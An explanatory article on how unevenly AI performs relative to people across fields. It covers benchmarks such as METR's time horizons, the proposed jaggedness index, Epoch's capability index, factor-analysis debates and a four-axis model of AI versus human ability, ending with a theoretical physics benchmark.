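# Is AI's advantage over humans in intellectual work uniform across fields?

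## What does it mean for AI to be ahead of people in a field?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take on almost every kind of intellectual work, from programming and mathematics to medicine and law. The best models outperform every human specialist on some tasks but do worse than a competent one on others.

Two results published on 20 November 2026 show how much AI's performance relative to people varies by field. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that generations of mathematicians had failed to settle. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it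 a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The second result, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presents new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had models score philosophical arguments. The models did this less well than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's coverage.

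AI may not pass people in mathematics and philosophy at about the same time, even though both are abstract subjects that people find hard. Whether AI pulls ahead in every field or only in some is an empirical question, but "ahead" and "uniform" can each mean several things, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

### Ahead by what measure?

Philosophy has nothing like Lean's proof checker, which passes or fails a proof regardless of anyone's opinion, and this affects what being ahead can mean there. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and similar subjects, each rated by hand for qualities such as correctness, clarity and strength. One of the positions purports to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought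 to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because the first premise only reports a belief. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the objection an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, one of the leading models of mid-2025, gave it 0.9.

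Opus 4 is several generations old. METR's result suggests that Opus 4's successors still have some of the same weakness, although METR's test may differ a good deal from this one.

Cooper and colleagues grade a model by how closely its ratings agree with human ratings, most of which come from a single rater. A model with better judgement than that rater would score lower wherever the two disagreed, so the test can show a model catching up with people but can hardly show it surpassing them. To guard against this, the raters discussed their larger disagreements, and the main rater reviewed the cases where she differed most from the strongest models. The Aunt Dahlia verdict also looks like a blunder by any standard. Still, some of AI's apparent lag in fields like philosophy may come from grading models against human answers.

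Most comparisons between AI and people rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *ArgBench* (2026), for example, brings together 46 argumentation tasks covering five skills, and language models had the most trouble with judging the quality of an argument. Benchmarks usually measure how good the answers are, but someone who has to get work done also cares about speed, cost and reliability, which can favor the side with worse answers. A system whose answers are slightly worse than an expert's may still be the better choice if it takes two minutes and the expert takes a day. Even a system that gives better answers on average may be unusable if one in twenty is disastrous.

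The argument over METR's best-known measure is largely about reliability. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. During 2026 the original task set came close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score near the maximum and a benchmark no longer separates them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought the alarm came from the choice of threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress if one demands 80% success, and more at 95%. Marcus is right that a worker who fails half the time is not a substitute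 for one who seldom fails. But as he grants, the 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% curve, so a stricter threshold lowers AI's standing without much changing its rate of improvement. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer.

### Ahead of whom?

Whether AI is ahead of people in a field depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose that on a test of a hundred questions on tax law, a typical adult answers 30 correctly, a practising tax adviser 70, the best adviser in the country 88, and a group of five good advisers who may confer 93. An AI system that answers 80 is far ahead of the typical adult and comfortably ahead of the practising adviser, but behind the best adviser and the group. If it answers 90 next year, a newspaper could truthfully report that AI has overtaken the best human adviser, but a firm that puts five people on every hard case would still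 have a reason to do so.

A human baseline is the human performance that an AI system is compared with, and the usual baseline has changed over time. Karnofsky (2025) describes this change in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*. Older benchmarks compared specialised systems with the general population on tasks such as recognising objects in pictures or transcribing speech. By the start of 2025, prominent benchmarks compared general-purpose systems with experts on problems that take experts hours. Headlines over that period repeatedly reported that AI had reached "human level", while the people it was compared with became steadily more skilled.

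METR compares AI with people who fall somewhere between the general public and expert insiders. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that a capable person with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could finish in two hours. Somebody who has worked on the project for years might need a fraction of that time, so a model that matches the contractor can still be well behind the experienced insider.

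Comparisons between fields can also mislead when the human baseline changes without notice. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates its method with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about two standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and about one below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. But the competition average comes from a select group of entrants, whom the paper itself treats as experts, while the puzzle average comes from people in general. If ordinary adults had taken the mathematics test, the model's lead there would have looked larger and the contrast between the two tasks sharper. (The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, passed the human average on the puzzles as well.) This is a minor fault in the paper, since the example is only meant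 to show how the calculation works, but people mix baselines in the same way wherever they compare headline results from different fields.

### What would "uniform" mean?

A uniform advantage could mean that AI is at the same level relative to people in every field, that it improves at the same pace in every field, or that it overtakes people in every field at about the same time. Any one of these can be true while another is false. In the invented cases below, human experts score 100 in both fields, and AI gains a fixed number of points a year.

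| What is the same in both fields | Law: AI's score now and yearly gain | Chemistry: AI's score now and yearly gain | When AI reaches the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace only | 50, +10 | 80, +10 | Law in 5 years, chemistry in 2 |
| Date of overtaking only | 40, +30 | 80, +10 | Both in 2 years |
| Present level only | 90, +10 | 90, +2 | Law in 1 year, chemistry in 5 |

All three would be true at once only if AI were at the same level in every field at every date, which is a much stronger claim than that AI is improving in every field.

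The actual evidence looks most like the top row. METR found similar exponential trends when it measured time horizons outside its usual software tasks, but with different absolute values, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. With exponential growth, a large gap in horizons can amount to a fairly short delay. In METR's original chart, task lengths doubled about every four months. If two fields both kept to that pace and their horizons differed by a factor of a thousand, the field with the shorter horizon would be about ten doublings behind, or a little over three years. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that both fields keep the same pace. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. AI's standing is lowest on that kind of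 work.

The unit used to measure pace can also decide which tasks appear to be improving faster, even when each unit describes the data accurately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, succeed at its research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost identical in percentage points, at 23 and 22. The longer tasks improved faster in relative terms, because their success rate grew 2.7-fold while the rate for shorter tasks doubled. But the shorter tasks improved faster when measured by the reduction in failures, which was about 30%, compared with 25% for the longer tasks.

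Whether AI is ahead in a field also depends on what counts as a field. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. These are all AI research tasks at one company in one year, and a single score for "AI research" would average over the differences between them. Any comparison between fields therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks chosen to represent each one.

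### The history of the idea

Before language models existed, people had noticed that machines can be good at tasks humans find hard and bad at tasks humans find easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult performance on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without conscious effort and think of them as simple. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people do it badly and with effort, which they mistake for a sign that it is intrinsically difficult. Engineers who want to copy human skills should therefore expect the effortless ones to be the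 hardest.

Moravec's argument has not held up perfectly. Karnofsky notes that recognising images and speech, both ancient skills on Moravec's account, no longer count as major challenges for AI. When OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which computers had always been best at. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox ever predicted much, and reads it as a record of which problems AI researchers found worth working on. Moravec's evolutionary reasoning also doesn't explain the contrast of November 2026, because proving theorems and weighing philosophical arguments are both recent, effortful, abstract skills.

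That contrast more likely comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 all the major general-purpose models used this method to improve their reasoning, and that the striking gains came where answers are easy to verify. A proof is easier to score than an objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument.

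This use of the word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it. Eighteen tasks, on devising and launching a new shoe, lay inside the frontier, meaning GPT-4 could do them well. On these, the consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced results that graders scored more than 40% higher. The experimenters chose another task to lie outside the frontier, in which consultants had to advise a company's chief executive using a spreadsheet and interview notes. On that task, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

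The two kinds of task did not look very different to the people doing them. The metaphor was meant to convey that the boundary of what AI can do is uneven and, in Morris and colleagues' summary, does not follow what people perceive as difficult. GPT-4 has long been superseded, so the experiment no longer shows where the boundary lies. It is still a reason to worry that capable professionals may not notice when they have crossed it, though a single task outside the frontier is weak evidence of how much harm that does.

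In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word "jagged", previously used for tasks, to AI systems themselves. He used "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve complex mathematical problems but answer incorrectly that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Current models no longer make that mistake, but the term is still used, and OpenAI now also describes the benefit its researchers get from AI as "jagged".

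Jaggedness here means unevenness in an AI system's abilities relative to people's, so it depends on the people as much as on the system. A fine barrister may be hopeless at geometry, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups rather than individuals. Even a large population does better at some things than at others, so they call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. By this definition, a system that was equally good at recognising faces and at multiplying ten-digit numbers in its head would be extremely jagged, because people are much better at the first. Their baseline is also an unaided human population. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since people at work have calculators, search engines and the same AI systems they are being compared with.

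## How uneven are AI abilities when measured against people's?

Morris and colleagues turned this definition of jaggedness into a number in January 2026, so that developers could publish it for each model and governments could watch how it changes. For each task, they first subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. AI can be so far ahead of people on a task that one enormous z-score would outweigh the rest, so they limit each z-score to between −C and C, using C = 3 in their example.

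z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these capped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average.

J = √( Σ(z − z̄)² / N )

J is 0 for a model that is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task. It therefore doesn't measure how good a model is. A model that beats the average person by two standard deviations at everything gets the same score as one that trails by two at everything. The maximum is C, which a model reaches when it is at the upper cap on half the tasks and at the lower cap on the other half.

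### Working through the index

The Gemini example illustrates the method. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, questions right | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
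| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles solved | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 1.99 + 1.02) to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 2.29 − 0.47). Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as Gemini becoming smoother, because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

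Two tasks are too few to conclude much about either model. The gap could mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusually good at mathematics and ordinary at everything else, or that it was strong nearly everywhere with one odd weakness, and J is the same in both cases.

J also fell partly because the tests have maximum scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 AIME questions right, so it could gain at most about half a standard deviation there, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. Some narrowing was therefore likely whatever Google did. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would look jagged, because human scores are distributed differently on each. Its z-scores would be 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, which gives J = 0.47. Today's best models are near the maximum on the puzzles. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's ARC-AGI-1 score as 98.5%, which is 1.5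 standard deviations above the human average in the table.

The cap of ±3 distorts the index at both ends of the scale. If adults average 99% on some everyday task, with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 50% is 49 standard deviations behind and a model that scores 95% is four behind, but the cap turns both into −3. The index therefore can't reflect most progress on the tasks that nearly everyone finds easy, which are the ones that made people call AI jagged. At the other end, if one model has uncapped z-scores of 10 and 0 on two tasks and its successor has 40 and 1, the gap between the tasks has almost quadrupled, yet J falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, or replacing the standard deviation with a measure based on medians, which is less sensitive to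 extreme values.

The choice of tasks matters even more. If someone tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine mathematics tests like AIME and one puzzle test, with the same z-scores as before, J would be 0.90. That is almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's value on the original pair, even though the older model has not changed. A fair index needs a principled list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues discuss where one might come from. Psychologists' catalogues of mental abilities have a manageable ten to twenty headings, but doing well under those headings may not translate into useful work. Lists of practical skills are closer to what users care about, but they can be unwieldy: the American occupational database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills. A list based on what people use AI for would keep changing as prices and habits change. Morris and colleagues leave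 the measurement of real models on a full list to later research, so J has so far only been defined and illustrated with an example.

### The evidence for one general ability

A different body of work makes AI look much less uneven. A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others too, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this regularity to combine 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its central assumption fits in one line:

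expected score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. S is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, so two models that never took the same test can be compared through the tests each shares with other models. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a capability of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150.

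The fit is good, which it would not be if models' strengths were scattered at random. Epoch AI also compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs, with at least five models in common for each pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding is thus nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test.

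In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, a single dimension underlying performance across many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies the method psychologists use to measure this factor to 156 language models and ten benchmarks, and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60% in people. Taken at face value, one dimension accounts for more of the variation among language models than among people.

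There are good reasons not to take the correlation between AI models' scores on different tests at face value. The most obvious is that the models differ enormously in age. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, reading, arithmetic and shoe size would correlate strongly, because all three increase with age. Epoch AI raises the same problem with its own figures, since METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

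Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement expected from release dates alone.

Model size, rather than intelligence, may explain the remainder. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that treated size separately no longer needed that factor, described the scores more simply, and predicted results on unfamiliar tests better. This is a serious objection to calling the factor "general intelligence", but a weaker one to the idea that models improve across the board, since making a model bigger does raise most of its scores.

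Krakauer also reports that the general factor, G, has weakened over time, which would suggest that AI is becoming more specialised. The paper's title refers to both a rise and a fall of G, but the evidence for the fall is much weaker. On four benchmarks, G accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. But the 64% is based on only four models, which can differ along at most three independent dimensions. The largest dimension would therefore account for at least a third of the variation, and in practice a good deal more, even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The benchmarks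 were also old, and strong models had bunched together near the top, where small differences in score are mostly noise. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, G never accounted for less than 90% of the variation on the same four benchmarks.

The ADeLe Team, which developed a method for rating the abilities that each test question demands, objects to using factor analysis on AI. The team argues that factor analysis works on people because human abilities are stable from one generation to the next and because psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. Neither is true of AI. Different groups have found one, two and three factors in language models, depending on which models and benchmarks they included. Many benchmarks also don't test what their names suggest. In nine of the 14 that the team examined, the questions depended on none of the abilities that the designers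 meant to test.

Their alternative rates every question on how much it requires of each of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. They then build a profile of a model by working out how far up each scale it can go before it starts to fail. Given one question that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, would get right and one it would get wrong, they could use its profile to identify which was which about 85% of the time, even on kinds of task not used to build the profile. A single overall score can't distinguish between individual questions in this way. However, the 15 models the team profiled are all old now, and the team has called for a new version of the scales.

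### "Claudiness"

Even in Epoch's data, models differ along a little more than one dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The top one captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it, as one would expect of general capability. Most of the rest looked like noise, but one borderline pattern separated models that were good at agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks in a simulated company, from models that were good at interpreting video and images and at very hard mathematics. Burnham called this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models furthest towards the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five furthest the other way were all OpenAI's.

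This small effect is evidence about why scores rise together. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise all the scores together. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers fund progress in all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Burnham treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become great at math as a result.

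Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and behind GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%. The scores don't show whether Anthropic worked on mathematics specifically or its models became more capable in general. If progress in a field depends on targeted work, AI's lead in each field depends heavily on where companies spend money, and a field that nobody pays for could stay behind indefinitely.

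### Rising together without resembling people

The general factor describes how models differ from one another, while the jaggedness index describes how a model differs from people. The two therefore need not conflict, although the ADeLe Team thinks it inconsistent to believe both that models have only a few underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. The invented scores below show how much the two measures can differ, with a human standard deviation of 20 points on both tests.

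| | Mathematics | Puzzles | Jaggedness index J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 50 | 25 | 1.38 |
| Model C | 80 | 40 | 1.75 |
| Human average | 40 | 70 | |

Model C is two standard deviations above people at mathematics and one and a half below them at puzzles, and the models become more uneven as they improve. A reader who saw only the first three rows would miss this and conclude that the models differ only in how much of one ability they have. Every model scores exactly half as much on puzzles as on mathematics, so the two tests correlate perfectly and a single factor accounts for all the variation between models.

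Factor analysis can't detect how uneven AI abilities are relative to people's, because it works on differences among the models. The ADeLe Team points out that an ability that every model of a generation has, or that every model lacks, produces no such differences and so never shows up as a factor. If all language models lacked some skill that every ten-year-old has, the general factor would look just as strong.

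Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, attributes jaggedness to the poor correlation between two axes, one for human abilities and one for those of language models. Psychologists can summarize human abilities on a single axis because human brains resemble one another, and Epoch can do the same for language models because they are also alike. If people took AI benchmarks and models took IQ tests, Lewis expects that a general factor would still appear in each group but would be much weaker. Human abilities are only the usual reference point. A bat scientist, Lewis suggests, would credit humans with "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

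### Four skills instead of one

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it put human scores on Epoch's scale. Ordinary people did far better than many models on ARC-AGI puzzles and on a test of predicting simple physical events from pictures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, people with doctoral training in other fields scored 22%, which is worse than guessing among four options, while models did well. A single scale cannot place people both above and below the same models, so at the end of August 2026 the lab replaced it with a model that has four scales.

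The method extends Epoch's by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one, so a test-taker can be strong in one area and weak in another. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights for how much it draws on each ability. To predict a score, the program multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the difficulty, and passes the total through an S-curve that starts at the score guessing would achieve. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores, and keeps the range of plausible values so that every estimate comes with an uncertainty. The test-takers are AI models and nine human groups: the average person, the skilled generalist, the domain expert, a committee of each of these, the top performer, and two groups of high-school students.

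The lab named the four axes after looking at which benchmarks depended almost entirely on one of them.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models against the human tiers, end of August 2026 | Projected crossings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge, FrontierMath | Above all nine tiers, with a probability of 85 to 95% | Already past |
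| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, physical prediction from pictures | Above the average person, roughly at the level of the skilled generalist, below the expert tiers | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software, remote work and similar settings | Above some of the lower tiers and just reaching the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
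| Older question-answering tests | Mostly saturated benchmarks of common sense and reading | Below people, but no current model has taken the tests that define the axis | None |

If these positions are right, the best models in the same month were ahead of committees of experts on one kind of ability and about level with a bright non-specialist on two others. That spread is much larger than one would guess from Epoch's single index. The four-axis version is also far better than a one-axis version at predicting scores that the lab held back, even without the lab's extra assumptions about people and model families. The case for more than one dimension is therefore stronger than the case for these particular four, or for the dates.

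The science axis probably overstates AI's advantage. On GPQA Diamond, experts in the relevant subject scored 81% and the best model 95%. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, chemists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model 81%. But the questions test recall across a whole discipline, which individual scientists have little reason to develop. The lab notes that every model since 2023 scores above the human tiers on this axis, although nobody thinks the 2023 models were better scientists than people. It interprets the result as a lead in breadth of knowledge more than in doing research.

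Missing data are the main weakness elsewhere. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, about six for each test-taker. With so few scores, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of axes, and the lab had to add two assumptions to make them agree. One is a mild expectation that each new model in a family improves on the last. The other is a strict rule that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. This rule builds in the idea that experts are better all round, though a superb tax lawyer may well be worse at visual puzzles than a clever student.

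The expert tier for fluid intelligence depends heavily on this rule, because the lab's list of human scores has no results from domain experts on any of the three benchmarks that define the axis. Average people scored 77% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and graduates in technical subjects scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. The lab placed experts above these groups largely by assumption, so the spring 2027 crossing is the date for AI overtaking people for whom the lab has no scores on these puzzles.

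Later events also suggest that date was too late. GPT-6 Astra, released within weeks of the forecast, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. A newer test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, requires the solver to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. When it launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% and that, on 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

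The 99.9% score came from an OpenAI setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, the same model scored 62.7%. This 37-point gap is bigger than many gaps between models, and a jaggedness profile would look quite different depending on which score it used. Even the lower score is far above 1%. Abstract puzzles have been the standard example of something people can do and AI can't, but they are no longer a good one.

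The agentic axis is the least certain. The lab lists no human scores for the three benchmarks that define it, so people's position depends on a few related measurements, such as the 72% that people unfamiliar with the software scored on a test of computer use. Four of the ten runs of the final program reached a different solution, which puts the human tiers considerably lower on this axis. In those four runs, AI is about to pass every human tier at agentic work but has not yet caught the average person at fluid intelligence. Both solutions fit the existing scores equally well. The lab's headline dates come from the six runs that agreed, and a six-to-four split gives little reason for confidence in them.

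The dates are very uncertain in any case. The lab extends the trend of the previous year and a half in a straight line, and at the 95% level the range of possible crossing dates stretches by several more years, in some cases to 2035. The lab's formula also probably makes AI look more rounded than it is, because it lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. Real work often needs several skills at once, and an analyst's brilliance can't make up for being unable to use a computer. The lab tried a version in which a task requires every skill, but the program failed to find a stable answer.

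### The problem of scale

All these measures require quantifying differences in ability, which Lewis doubts anyone can do. A thermometer has an interval scale, meaning that one extra degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better, and the gap between them may not equal the gap between people who get four and two.

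As with the success rates of OpenAI's research agents, which field seems to be improving faster depends on the unit, and Epoch's S-curve adds another unit. Suppose that in one year AI's score in law rises from 50 to 75, and its score in chemistry rises from 90 to 95. Law has gained five times as many points, but errors have halved in both fields. On the S-curve, if both tests separated models equally sharply, the gain in law would be about one and a half times the gain in chemistry. The right comparison depends on what the scores are for, so it can't be determined from the scores alone. Halving the errors may matter most for a system that files tax returns unsupervised. For a system that suggests research ideas, a hit rate of 5% might already be transformative, and further gains a bonus.

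Epoch presents its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this evenness comes from the S-curve, not from the data. Likewise, the step from 85 to 100 in IQ equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention, because psychologists set the scores to follow a bell curve. Other curves fit AI benchmarks about equally well, and a straight-line version in Epoch's own paper explained the scores as well as the S-curve did. As Lewis concedes, a different curve would not change the broad picture much. It would mostly affect the distances between particular models.

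Researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. According to Epoch AI, the record on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Many new benchmarks arrived at about the same time, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, which seems right, because the same pattern would appear if progress had sped up and the benchmarks had become better at separating models for unrelated reasons.

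The best available index can show which models are relatively good at mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics than at software. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with 160 overall, and less well elsewhere. But according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales every specialised index to the same level as the general one, so two fields that advance at very different speeds can look alike.

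The jaggedness index avoids one version of this problem by measuring AI performance in standard deviations of human scores. If human scores follow a bell curve, a z-score of 2 means the model does better than about 98% of the group. But a standard deviation of mathematical skill and a standard deviation of puzzle skill are equal only relative to how much people vary in each skill. The index needs a cap because there are no human scores beyond the best person's to calibrate the scale.

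Stretching or squeezing a test's scale doesn't change the order of scores, so a model that scores above the average lawyer stays above. Lewis thinks people can often rank large gaps as well, just as most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. For other comparisons, Lewis recommends arguing about specific things in their own units, such as security incidents or unemployment, instead of general capability.

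Forecasts of when AI will overtake people depend on the scale used to measure progress. In the invented law example, AI went from 50 to 75 in a year. If experts score 95, AI would reach them in about ten more months by continuing to gain 25 points a year, about 20 months by moving at a constant speed along an S-curve like Epoch's, or about 28 months by halving its errors every year. All three forecasts extend a straight line through the same two scores and differ only in the scale of the axis.

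## In which fields does AI outdo experts, and in which do experts still lead?

It is easier to tell whether AI or humans are ahead than by how much, because the order of two scores on the same test doesn't depend on the scoring scale. But many published comparisons tested models that are now out of date, and the people in them are often not the experts a reader would picture.

### Theoretical physics

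*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers, changed the conditions, and adjusted their existing code to get the new answer. Anyone else has to find the paper, understand it, rebuild the calculation and then adapt it. One problem is to find the Page time, a quantity in black hole theory, in a four-dimensional setting. A 2021 paper covers the five-dimensional case. The solver has to rewrite its equations for four dimensions and solve them by computer, taking care near their singular points. One of the 2021 paper's own authors needed about a day.

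GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent able to search the web and write code, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models that anyone can download solved 27 and 21. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to a specialist. On the Page time problem, for instance, two of them used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

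No physicist sat the whole test, so human performance has to be estimated. Chandra and colleagues think a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The contributors' own solutions also give a rough baseline. Several more of Astra's answers were initially marked wrong, but the contributors checked and found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. Their first answers therefore contained more errors than Astra's. The specialists may have taken less care than they would over a published result, and some of them had used AI tools. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that people are still better at well-defined physics calculations.

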